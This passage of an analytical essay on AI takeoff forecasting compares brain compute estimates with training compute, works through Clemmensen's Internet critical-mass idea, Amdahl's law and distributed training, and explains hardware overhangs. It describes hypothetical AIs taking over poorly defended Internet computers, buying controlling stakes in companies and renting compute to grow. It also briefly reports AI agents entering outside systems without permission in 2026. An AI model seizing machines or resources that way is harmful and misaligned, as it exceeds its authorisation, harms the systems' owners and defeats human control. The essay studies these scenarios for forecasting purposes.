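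That was a weak test of the yardstick, because supercomputers were being used for other work. In 1998 Moravec had asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person when millions of humans were available cheaply. In 2004 he reported that several supercomputers could do more than 10^13 operations per second, but that none was available for robotics. The self-navigating vehicles he described used about 10^9 operations per second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy.

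A self-improving system may also need less or more computing power than one human brain. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Sullivan pointed out that most human intelligence is spent on being human, including seeing, hearing, talking and handling office politics. A machine that only designed chips could leave most of this out. But chips are designed by teams, and a single artificial engineer would add only one member. Bostrom estimated that a new chip takes about 400 engineers, and 400 brain equivalents come to between 4 × 10^16 and 10^20 operations per second.

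### Yudkowsky's budget

On 18 September 1998, in the same exchange by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that with computing power equal to one human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him (the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb), he could have an AI with better-than-human scientific and technological ability running within five years. The singularity would follow an hour to a year later. If he had substantially less computing power than a brain but a large part of the Internet, building the AI would probably take ten years. He wrote that no field outside his own would have to advance, and that "we passed the point of no return in 1996."

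He didn't say how much computing power he assumed a brain has, so by the estimates of the time, the budget could be anywhere from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. He also didn't derive the five years, but based them on confidence in his own ability.

The cheaper version of the plan contains a sound idea, that a slow computer can often do a fast computer's work if it has more time. Moravec mentions robot programs that took about an hour to find objects in a cluttered scene on a 10 MIPS machine. A 10,000 MIPS machine would need about four seconds. But by this reasoning, a tenth of the computing power should make the work take ten times as long. Yudkowsky's doubling makes sense only if most of the five years would be spent writing the program rather than waiting for it to run.

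Yudkowsky's forecast depended on a Manhattan Project-scale effort that was never funded, so it was never tested. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI and said 2005 would be better. He presented 2010 as a deadline for beating more destructive technologies, especially nanotechnology, and not as the most likely date. By then he had dropped the idea of running the AI across the Internet, mainly because such a public project would attract protest and regulation, and he planned to rent supercomputers instead. After the Singularity Institute opened, he marked much of the plan as obsolete, partly because he now thought a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed.

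Also in 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach "transcendence". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations with forecasters, he attributes this prediction to "a certain teenaged futurist" and calls it plainly wrong. On his personal website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier, which includes the 1998 budget, as the work of a different person whose opinions he does not share.

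He still held his belief about hardware after giving up the timetable. In the 2021 dialogue, he is confident that someone who really knew how to build a mind could make one at least as powerful as a human's with less computing power than a human brain uses productively.

### How much better software could save

In August 2001 Charles Hixson, a contributor to the lists, recalled a projection that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz. He calculated that about $10,000 would buy twice that by the end of the year. At one operation per cycle, 32 such processors perform 6.4 × 10^10 operations per second, about 1/1,600 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Eugene Leitl replied on 16 August, in a thread called *The Dazzle Effect*, asking why the number should be 32 and not 42, 420 or 2,783,144,711.

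Leitl thought a thinking machine would spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. If he was right, adding processors to one machine wouldn't help much, and operations per second is a poor measure of the requirement. He accepted Hixson's other point, that more computing power makes AI easier, but added that there was a threshold. Even if the Moon were made of computronium (matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows), he wrote, it would take "a whole lot of hard work" before it could threaten the Earth.

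This is a joke, but its point is correct. A computer without a program does nothing, however big it is. A big computer lets people use wasteful methods in place of understanding. Moravec had something like this in mind in 1974, when he imagined linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers and using the growing machine to evolve the algorithms. Kurzweil, whose forecasts relied more on hardware than most forecasts did, called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and attributed the rest to software.

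Yudkowsky later clarified this dispute by arguing that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power the job takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He argued that the computing power required must fall as knowledge accumulates, and that AGI becomes possible when the growing supply meets that requirement. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

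A hypothetical example shows how much software progress matters. Suppose AGI requires 10^17 operations per second today, the best computer does 10^12, and computers double in speed every two years. Hardware alone would close the gap in about 33 years. If better software also halves the requirement every two years, the gap closes in just under 17 years, when the requirement and the best computer's speed both reach about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. Someone who predicted hardware speeds correctly but ignored software would overestimate the wait by more than 16 years.

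The minimum requirement is much less clear. Bostrom's range already includes a thousandfold reduction, because moving from 10^17 to 10^14 means replacing each group of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job with less computation. He noted that unless researchers can work out the replacement without first building a whole brain, they will get this reduction only after they already have a human-level AI. The first system would then need far more computing power than later ones. He guessed that the entry level would be no lower than about 10^14, even with very advanced optimisation.

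Yudkowsky's case for a lower level starts with how slow neurons are. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps in a quick act of perception. It compensates by using huge numbers of neurons at once. A fast chip can imitate this parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but many slow processors generally can't imitate a fast one, because some calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next. For those calculations, a chip may need far fewer operations in total than the brain. He also argued that it takes less computation for precise hardware to imitate noisy hardware than the reverse.

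These are good reasons to think a machine could need less computation than the brain, but they don't show how much less. He also notes that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. That figure concerns the energy each operation takes, so it doesn't show that intelligence could work with half a million times fewer operations.

In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec replies that evolution had no foresight, so human engineers with the same computing power should be able to find a design without much difficulty, perhaps with ten or a hundred times the brain's computation to make up for their ignorance. Yudkowsky answers that, in that case, supercomputers should already have done better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. He adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes from this that AGI will arrive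 when computers can draw 20 watts. I think he is right that the brain's computing power can't tell us when AGI will be invented. But it does show that about 10^17 operations per second is enough for *some* program, and nobody knew that about McCarthy's 1 MIPS.

### Creating a system and running it

All these brain estimates give the operations per second needed to run a finished mind, and leave out the computation needed to produce one. Moravec saw the difference in 1998. Robots, unlike animals, can copy what another machine has learned, so he imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would do the learning once and pass the results to any number of robots. For a robot with a human-scale computer, a year of such training would take about 3 × 10^24 operations.

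Modern AI works much like this. During training, a program runs through many examples and adjusts itself after each batch to reduce its errors. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. The computation needed for training depends on the computation needed to run the system, because the system has to run on every example. If one example takes 10^12 operations and the system learns from ten trillion examples, training takes at least 10^25 operations.

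The computation used to train a model is most fairly compared with what a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 in that time. According to published estimates, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The table repeats the comparison for other estimates of the brain's speed.

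| Brain's speed (operations per second) | Brain's total over 30 years | GPT-4's training, as a multiple | Grok 4's training, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 9.5 × 10^22 | 210 | 5,300 |
| 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 | 21 | 530 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 26 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| 2 × 10^19 (detailed simulation) | 1.9 × 10^28 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

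Operations in a chip and in a synapse are not equivalent, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. But Grok 4's training used more computation than 30 years of a human brain on every estimate except the detailed simulation. Neither model went on to redesign itself beyond human ability without people, even though their computers, unlike Blue Gene/L in 2005, were being used for AI. A brain's worth of computation, even over a lifetime, is therefore not enough with whatever software is available.

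By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky's budget looks small. Five years on a machine that matches Moravec's estimate for the brain comes to 1.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training. With Bostrom's upper estimate, it comes to 4 × 10^25, about twice GPT-4's total and a thirteenth of Grok 4's. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. By Moravec's estimate, it could have run a brain at about 1/67 of normal speed, but GPT-4's training would have taken it more than 400,000 years.

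Yudkowsky would not have planned to use his computing power this way, because in *The Plan to Singularity* he expected a seed AI to need a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. A hand-written program needs little training, so the failure of his forecast doesn't prove that his hardware was too small. But nobody has built a seed AI by hand, and the systems that came closest to general ability learned most of what they can do. Yudkowsky has since admitted that when he argued with Hanson he underrated how well AI designs would generalise without tinkering for each field.

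A human lifetime of computation may also be too low an estimate of what is needed to create a mind, because a baby inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped. Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 someone on the Internet added up the computation in all the brains that came before modern humans and got about 10^43 operations. That is 2 × 10^16 times the computation used to train Grok 4. He dismissed this estimate, as he had Moravec's, because engineers don't search for designs the way evolution does. It is also so high that, as an upper estimate, it rules out almost nothing.

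Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, nevertheless used the brain in 2020 to estimate how much computation training would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave "transformative AI" a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her report with predicting both the AI boom and the success of scaling, which means making systems more capable by training larger ones with more computation. That success supports her focus on the total computation used in training, but it doesn't show how many operations per second would match a brain, because larger systems would have improved whatever that number was.

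Creating a system takes so much more computation than running it that anyone with enough computers to create one can easily run it. Completing Grok 4's training in 100 days would require computers that perform about 6 × 10^19 operations per second. The same computers could then run about 58,000 minds that each needed 10^15 operations per second.

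## How many connected machines would it take?

The computation for a self-improving system doesn't have to come from one computer. In February 1995, Moravec wrote that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand supercomputers or a million personal computers. He assumed that an average supercomputer did a billion operations per second, so the total would be 10^13 operations per second, or 10 million from each personal computer. Moravec was only comparing capacities, not suggesting that linking a million personal computers would produce a mind. A year later, Clemmensen suggested something close to that, with the Internet as the link.

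### From one workstation to the whole Internet

Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, expected the first self-improving system to be a person and a computer working so closely that they formed a single intelligence. By intelligence he meant "technical creativity", so the pair only had to be modestly better than the best human at inventing technology. The person would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, and turn data into moving pictures, much like a flight simulator. The person would respond using a joystick and a microphone. He thought the hardware of the time was probably good enough and only the software was missing.

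He preferred this arrangement to AI alone because it needed no breakthrough in understanding how people think. Each part was also immediately useful, so people could develop it gradually.

Once the pair existed, it would first rewrite its own software until it made the best possible use of every computer it could reach, probably every computer on the Internet. Clemmensen allowed "a few hours at most" for this. It would then buy controlling stakes in suitable companies, have them build automated machine tools, and order more computers to add to itself. He estimated that a merely human-level intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this second phase, and that the system might need only hours. With the new machinery it could make nanotechnological assemblers, devices that build other devices atom by atom. He thought its growth after that was impossible to predict.

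On 9 October 1996, Clemmensen told the Extropians list a livelier version. At 2 a.m. an MIT student connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and a graphical display, and tests it by asking it to improve itself. At about 4 a.m. the improved program is spreading from his dormitory to the rest of the campus, and by 6 a.m. it has taken over every computer on the Web. Before the stock market closes that afternoon, the student controls a string of companies.

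Neither version includes a calculation for these times. Going from one workstation to the roughly 13 million computers then on the Internet takes about 24 doublings, so a four-hour spread means one doubling every ten minutes. It's conceivable that a program could be copied that quickly, but Clemmensen's paper doesn't discuss the separate problem of getting 13 million copies to think together.

### The critical mass

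Hanson spent much of that autumn asking why this technology should bring faster growth than earlier ones had. On 3 October, Clemmensen argued that the computer contributes substantially to the intelligence of the pair, that computers are improving exponentially, that a more intelligent system can improve itself faster, and that there is therefore a fast feedback loop. His argument contains no quantities, so it is as consistent with a loop that fades out as with one that runs away.

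Hanson replied with an early form of his 1998 objection, that computers had improved at a steady rate however large the industry grew, and asked what level of computerisation would start the new effect. Clemmensen answered on 8 October that it would start with the first joint system. But nobody could tell by looking at a person at a workstation whether person and machine formed such a system. In September, Clemmensen had described computer makers that use their own machines to design the next generation as "primitive precursors", not yet integrated tightly enough to run away, but he gave no measure of how tight the integration had to be.

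Hanson tried again on 11 October. People had half a century of experience with computers and plenty of feedback, but growth had stayed relatively steady. He said Clemmensen needed a good explanation of why his scenario hadn't happened yet.

In the reply that Hanson quoted on 14 October, Clemmensen said that the computing power available to his imaginary researcher had recently been growing much faster because machines were joining the Internet. He said the takeoff had not happened "as of last week" because critical mass had not yet been reached. The last missing piece might be computing power, a program for displaying information, a decision-support package or a knowledge database. Once it was in place, the Internet might become "super-critical", and a single seed could set off a phase change, as when a liquid freezes.

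Hanson objected that machines had been joining the Internet for a long time without any visible takeoff, so Clemmensen had to be assuming that the effect would begin only beyond some critical number of machines. Decision-support and display programs had also been around for a while, so Clemmensen had to be assuming that some version nobody had seen would have a special effect. Both assumptions looked like wishful thinking to Hanson.

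The record up to then supported Hanson. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3* (Zakon, 1998) lists 1,961 Internet hosts (named machines) in October 1985 and 12,881,000 in July 1996. That is more than a 6,500-fold increase, and no takeoff came with it. But a threshold could still have existed at some larger number, just as water at 60 degrees gives little sign that it will boil at 100. Hanson's objection shows only that Clemmensen had no evidence for a critical number.

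Uranium has a critical mass because neutrons escape through the surface of a lump, and a bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a larger share of its neutrons split another atom. This raises *k*, and the critical mass is the mass at which *k* reaches 1. Physicists can measure *k* in a small lump and calculate the critical mass before anyone assembles it. Clemmensen needed a similar link between the number of connected machines and the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. More machines could test more changes to a program and so find more that work, but this would matter only if a shortage of machine time was holding programmers back. He offered no evidence that it was.

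By May 1998, Clemmensen preferred to compare the Internet's raw computing power to a supercooled liquid, which is below its freezing point but hasn't frozen. Some undeveloped software was the crystal that would make it freeze. This answers Hanson better, because a supercooled liquid looks ordinary until the crystal arrives. But a thermometer can show whether water is supercooled only because its freezing point is known, and nobody knew how much computing power the Internet would need before such software could set off a takeoff.

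Clemmensen had no grounds for estimating how many machines a self-improving system would need, and in these exchanges he never gave a number. In 1996 he had predicted that the singularity would come within ten years, and in January 2002 he called that prediction arbitrary. In the same message he guessed that more than 100 million computers were so poorly protected that someone could take them over. He was estimating how many machines were available, not how many the system would need.

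### Estimating the number

The missing estimate is easy to write down. If *N* is the number of connected machines required, then

*N* = *C* / (*m* × *a* × *e*).

*C* is the computation the system needs, in operations per second, and *m* is the speed of one machine. *a* is the share of the machines' total capacity that the system can get, since owners switch their computers off or use them for other things. *e* is the efficiency, meaning the useful work the machines do together divided by the work they would do if they never had to wait for one another.

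Here *m* is 10^8 operations per second (100 MIPS), a reasonable figure for a mid-1990s personal computer. The table uses two of the brain estimates for *C*, Moravec's 10^14 and Bostrom's upper figure of 2.5 × 10^17.

| Share available (*a*) | Efficiency (*e*) | Machines needed if *C* = 10^14 | Machines needed if *C* = 2.5 × 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 million | 2.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 million | 25 billion |
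| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 million | 250 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 billion | 2.5 trillion |

These numbers can be compared with host counts from the Internet Domain Survey, which Network Wizards ran in the 1990s. The survey originally counted hosts by going through the domain name system, the Internet's directory of names, and downloading each organisation's list of machines. Internet Systems Consortium's *About the Internet Domain Survey* explains that many organisations began blocking these downloads, and that by July 1997 the survey could get lists for only 75 per cent of the domains it found. From January 1998 it instead checked numerical addresses and counted those that had a name.

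| Survey | Hosts counted | Hosts that answered a ping |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 9,472,000 | about 1.7 million |
| July 1996 | 12,881,000 | |
| January 1998 (new method) | 29,670,000 | about 5.3 million |
| July 1998 (new method) | 36,739,000 | |

The change of method accounts for some of the apparent tripling in the counts between January 1996 and January 1998. Rutkowski (1998), in *latest Internet strategic metrics*, adjusted the older figures and put growth at 40 to 50 per cent a year.

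A ping is a short message that a working machine normally answers. The survey pinged one host in a hundred and scaled up the result. *Internet Growth* (Gray 1996) gives 1.7 million replies for January 1996, and Network Wizards gives 5,331,640 for January 1998. Each figure is 18 per cent of the hosts counted. That share is only a rough guide to *a*, because some machines that don't answer are running behind a firewall and some that do answer are busy. But if 18 per cent of hosts were reachable and half their capacity was idle, *a* would be 0.09, so 0.1 is a fair guess.

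In July 1996 there were about 13 million hosts, which is more than the 1 million in the first row of the table but only about an eighth of the 100 million in the third. Clemmensen could therefore have defended "not yet reached" that October by assuming that *a* and *e* were both about 0.1. With perfect sharing, the Internet would have passed the critical mass years earlier.

That defence would not have lasted long. If the number of hosts grew by 45 per cent a year and the average machine doubled in speed every 18 months, their combined power grew 2.3-fold a year and reached the level in the third row around the end of 1998. No takeoff followed, so either the system needs far more than 10^14 operations per second, or *e* is far below 0.1, or nobody had the right software. We can't determine which from the host counts. With Bostrom's figure and the same *a* and *e*, the Internet of July 1998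 had fewer than one in 6,000 of the machines needed.

### Why a million machines don't do a million times the work

Apart from *C*, *e* is the least certain of the four quantities. Clemmensen had noticed the problem in groups of people. He wrote in his 9 October post that a large group isn't much more intelligent than its most intelligent member, partly because the members spend so much effort communicating, but he didn't apply the same reasoning to groups of computers.

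Yudkowsky had written that the Internet already held enough computing power for minds beyond the human level. In May 2001, James Rogers, another contributor to the list, replied in *AI over the Internet* (Rogers, 2001) that this didn't follow and that he was baffled to see so many knowledgeable people accept it. In his view, slow connections with long delays ruled out a large share of all algorithms, including those needed for essentially every plausible AI design.

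One limit applies even if the connections are perfect. Most jobs contain some steps that have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect. If a share *s* of the work must be done in sequence and *N* machines divide the rest equally, they finish the job

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as one machine would. Dividing this speed-up by *N* gives *e*. The table shows a job in which only 1 per cent of the work is sequential.

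| Machines | Speed-up | Efficiency (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 0.0001 |

However many machines join, the speed-up never reaches 100. This means *e* falls as *N* rises, so it can't be treated as a constant in the formula for *N*. On this job, 100 MIPS machines together never exceed 10^10 operations per second, so no number of them could match a computer that performs 10^14. The 100-million-machine case in the earlier table assumes that 10 million machines' worth of capacity is available and works at an efficiency of 0.1, which is possible only if less than one part in a million of the work is sequential.

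In Clemmensen's scenario, each round of improvement has to wait for the student. Suppose a round takes ten hours of computing on one workstation, then one minute for the student to look at the result and decide what to do next. With unlimited machines, the computing would take almost no time, but the student would still need the minute, and so could make at most 240 decisions between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. That may be enough to direct the spread of a program, but it isn't many for redesigning a mind. Clemmensen thought the system might eventually separate from its human partner, which would make it the machine-only AI that he considered much harder to build.

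Amdahl's law doesn't restrict someone who uses extra machines to do more work rather than to finish the same work sooner. A million computers can test a million different programs in the time one computer takes to test one. How much this helps depends on whether research needs many separate trials or one long chain of reasoning.

Slow links lower *e* further. A fast modem of 1996 sent about 3,600 bytes a second, and in the time it took to send one byte, a 100 MIPS computer could perform about 28,000 operations. Sharing work was worthwhile only if each byte sent accounted for much more computation than that. Searching for large prime numbers easily meets this condition, because a computer can work for days on a few bytes of input, but a brain-like program doesn't, because its parts signal one another all the time. Leitl was thinking of this in July 1998 when he called the machines and connections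 of the day too "pathetic" to do anything very constructive together. He expected this to change once every cellar had a powerful chip and several fast links.

John Marlow made a similar reply to Rogers, saying that the networks and computers of the future would be better. He was right about how much data a link can carry, but delay is harder to reduce because no signal travels faster than light. A message sent through optical fibre to the other side of the world and back takes at least a fifth of a second, during which a 100 MIPS machine could have done 20 million operations. Faster computers make this problem worse, since one a thousand times as fast would lose 20 billion operations to the same wait.

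Ordinary machines also drop out. If each one has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying connected for an hour, the chance that a thousand all stay connected is about 37 per cent, and for ten thousand it is less than one in 20,000. A large job therefore has to save its progress often or give the same piece of work to several machines. If it gives every piece to three, *e* can't be higher than a third.

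Rogers went further and argued that adding machines eventually makes a distributed system slower. Suppose a job takes one computer an hour, and coordination adds a hundredth of a second for every computer that takes part. With *N* computers, the job takes 3,600/*N* + 0.01*N* seconds. Sixty computers finish in about a minute and 600 finish in 12 seconds, but 6,000 need about a minute again. If the network is a hundred times slower, the job finishes fastest with 60 computers, which take two minutes, and 3,600 computers take slightly longer than one computer alone. This is why Rogers expected an AI on the Internet to reach its peak very early. He added that a seed AI could do this calculation itself and might decide not to spread.

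The result depends on how the computers coordinate. If each one combines the results of two others and passes them on, a million computers need only about 20 rounds of messages, and the coordination overhead grows much more slowly. Jobs made of unrelated pieces need almost no coordination. Yudkowsky proposed splitting the AI's work this way, into independent packages that would be brought back together a second, a minute or an hour later. Such a mind could have "large but very slow thoughts, or a huge number of small and fast thoughts", but no fast thought could be larger than its biggest single machine allowed.

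Rogers had a sound method for working out how fast a given algorithm could run on a given network. But nobody knew what algorithms an AI would use, so he couldn't prove that the whole idea was impossible, and Yudkowsky had no algorithm to show that it was possible. Rogers also gave "critical mass" a clearer meaning than Clemmensen had. In a passage that Marlow quoted, he said that the Internet's inefficiency might keep a seed AI from ever reaching critical mass, and that a well-designed cluster in someone's basement would beat the Internet by any useful measure.

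Hal Finney objected that the AI might need the Internet's computing power to become superhuman, but might already have to be superhuman to redesign itself for such a poor network. He allowed that an AI brilliant only at software design might manage the redesign. Yudkowsky conceded that if it couldn't, takeoff would have to wait until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. He didn't expect the wait to matter much. He thought software was the main obstacle, and that an AI able to take off with the Internet's help could do so on the fastest supercomputer a month or two later.

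This would make the number of connected machines almost irrelevant, but it assumes extremely fast progress in software. Suppose the Internet offered a hundred times as much usable computing power as the best supercomputer. To make up the difference in six weeks, better software would have to halve the required computation about once a week. If the requirement halved every two years, making up the difference would take about 13 years.

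### Training over long distances

Modern AI offers a partial test of the dispute between Rogers and Yudkowsky. During training, many chips work on different examples, then combine their adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the chips must exchange about 20 gigabytes. A good cluster connection of 400 gigabits a second can send this in 0.4 seconds, but a 1-gigabit office connection needs 160 seconds. In ordinary training, chips exchange everything after each short step, so the office machines would spend nearly all their time waiting.

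The solution resembles Yudkowsky's independent packages. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups combine their results only occasionally and in compressed form. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training across computers with different owners, used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Its December 2024 technical report describes using up to 14 groups of chips on three continents and reducing communication 400-fold. The chips spent 83 to 96 per cent of their time computing.

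In 2025 the company followed it with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned by attempting problems and keeping what worked. Volunteers' machines around the world generated the attempts, which suits slow connections because one attempt doesn't depend on another. In 2026 a different group described Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained from scratch over the Internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

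These results count against Rogers's claim that long-distance links rule out essentially every plausible AI design. But other evidence supports his idea of a basement cluster. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a single cluster of 200,000 chips, while INTELLECT-1 used 14 groups of eight chips, or 112 in all. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Each "machine" in these distributed projects was also a group of expensive data-centre chips with fast connections between them, so the projects' high efficiency is little evidence of how well a million home computers would work.

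Completing Grok 4's training in 100 days would require 6 × 10^19 operations per second. If *C* is set to that figure, and each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, *N* is about 150,000 when all the chips are available and achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. That is close to the size of Colossus. With home computers that can each do 10^13, and with *a* and *e* both back at 0.1, *N* is 600 million. Nobody has shown that an efficiency of even 0.1 is possible with that many home computers. The figure for *C* is also based on what it took to create one model, and isn't a measured threshold for self-improvement.

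In 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission. This doesn't test Clemmensen's critical mass, because getting into a machine is different from using it to become more capable. A test would need a system that used the first machines it gained to improve itself, then used that improvement to gain and exploit more machines than before. It would also have to keep repeating this cycle without people supplying the improvements.

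## What is a resource overhang, and what would it add to a takeoff?

A *resource overhang* is a stock of existing resources, mainly computers, that a new AI could use at once. Clemmensen's MIT student, for example, takes over computers that other people have already bought and connected. The takeover can finish within a day because nobody has to build a chip factory first.

A resource overhang that consists only of computers is usually called a hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody finishes the software. Many such systems would probably be running soon after the first. If somebody finishes the software while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

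### How the idea developed

The idea of a resource overhang predates the term. The cheaper version of Yudkowsky's 1998 plan relied on computers connected to the Internet. But he did not yet think extra computers would cause sudden change. In his exchange with Hanson that year, he listed "added power" as a source of slow improvement, not of the "sharp snaps" he expected from a seed AI.

By August 2001 Yudkowsky gave hardware a larger part. He wrote that the intelligence of a human-equivalent AI would probably rise sharply after a couple of weeks, because better software and "the absorption of additional hardware" would easily carry it to superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if what matters is how quickly the computing power arrives. An AI that absorbs a network in an afternoon would improve faster than one whose researcher buys a few processors a year.

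Even then, Yudkowsky didn't think a takeoff depended on the extra machines. In the May 2001 argument about the Internet, he guessed that an AI able to take off on the fastest supercomputer would need only another month or two before it could do so on the hardware its programmers had used to develop it. He still thought the Internet was worth using, because about ten million people might die during a delay of a few months. On this view, an overhang mainly brings the takeoff forward slightly.

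Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in "Hard Takeoff", a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. The AI then studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds weaknesses, and takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet. He thought this might require only fairly simple reasoning about millions of bytes of code, not genius. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make an AI of middling design improve ten times as fast, so the fifty years of changes would take five.

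The same post contains the earliest confirmed use of the term, in the phrase "a subtler sort of hardware overhang". Yudkowsky wrote as if his readers already knew it, so it may well be older. He compared processors, which ran at two billion cycles a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second at best. The processors were 20 million times faster, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into thought. He expected a sudden jolt if somebody found out how, because the fast machines were already in place.

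In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg connected the overhang with the date of the first human-level AI. They examined an argument they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. According to that argument, cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and somebody will probably write the software within another two decades, which puts human-level AI before 2060.

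Critics usually dispute that cheap hardware would lead to the software needed for AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of a joint conference talk, Sandberg (2010) reported that better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and several other fields, but that the link was often weak. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that AI might depend on rare insights, and on experiments that researchers have to finish before they can design the next ones.

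He then asked what each view implies for the speed of a takeoff. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so growth will at first be no faster than hardware growth. If software is the obstacle, computers will be well past the necessary speed by the time somebody has the missing idea, so developers will be able to run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately. The same would be true of a brain emulation (a scanned brain that runs as software) if neuroscience were the obstacle.

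Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, and pessimists a late and sharp one. He thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth, but one is possible if human-level AI needs far more computation than a brain performs and hardware improves slowly. The first system could then arrive late and still need all of the world's largest computer.

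Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute also saw the overhang as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AIs at much faster than human speed by the time somebody designs one. She added that software is easy to copy. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon developed the argument in their 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", where they called the idea a "computing overhang" and suggested that AIs could quickly outnumber people.

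In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included resource overhangs in a general account of takeoff, in which a system's speed of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. An overhang makes improvement easy for a while, because running a working program on more computers doesn't require a new idea.

### Idle machines, wasted machines, money and text

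These writers had several resources in mind, some of which an AI could get faster than others. The simplest is idle hardware. An AI could copy itself onto a home computer in minutes, although slow connections might waste most of the computing power it gained.

A busy computer can also be part of an overhang if its programs waste most of its power. The discussion site LessWrong uses the term mainly in this sense. Its *Computing Overhang* gives the example of a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

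Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about a runaway that uses this kind of waste. AI systems that can do AI research find better training methods and designs, and the better systems find more of them, all on existing chips and without waiting for new factories. However, this waste takes longer to exploit than an idle computer, because somebody has to invent a better program first. It's also hard to tell in advance how much waste there is.

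An AI could get other machines by paying for them. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined one that finds a kind of work with almost unlimited demand. It rents a lot of computing power, uses half of it to earn the rent, and keeps the other half for itself. The machines needn't be idle beforehand, because the AI can outbid their current users. But if it rents a large share of the world's computers, prices will rise, and half of the machines may no longer earn enough to cover the rent on all of them.

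Bostrom's *content overhang* is the written knowledge that a new AI has not yet read. A machine that reached human level and then read the whole Internet at high speed might learn a great deal in a short time. But a machine probably has to read a great deal to reach human level in the first place. Language models gained their abilities by reading first. A model that trains on ten trillion tokens reads roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person about 57,000 years at 250 words a minute without a break.

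Most public text is therefore no longer an untapped resource for a future AI. More may remain in private records and in experimental results that nobody has analysed properly. Yudkowsky also counted people's inefficient use of their own data as an overhang, and a better reasoner could learn more from the same data even after reading all of it.

### From computers to copies

The number of copies that a new AI could run is

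*n* = *A* / *c*,

where *A* is the computing power available and *c* is the computing power that one copy needs, both in operations per second.

Suppose one copy of an AI program needs 10^15 operations per second, and by the time somebody writes the program, a large company owns computers that perform 10^21. The company can run a million copies on the first day. If extra computing power can make the program run faster, the company can instead run a thousand copies at a thousand times the speed.

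Now suppose the first system needs all 10^21 operations per second that the largest cluster in existence can perform. Its developers can run only one copy. To run a second, they have to double the size of the cluster or halve the computing power the program needs.

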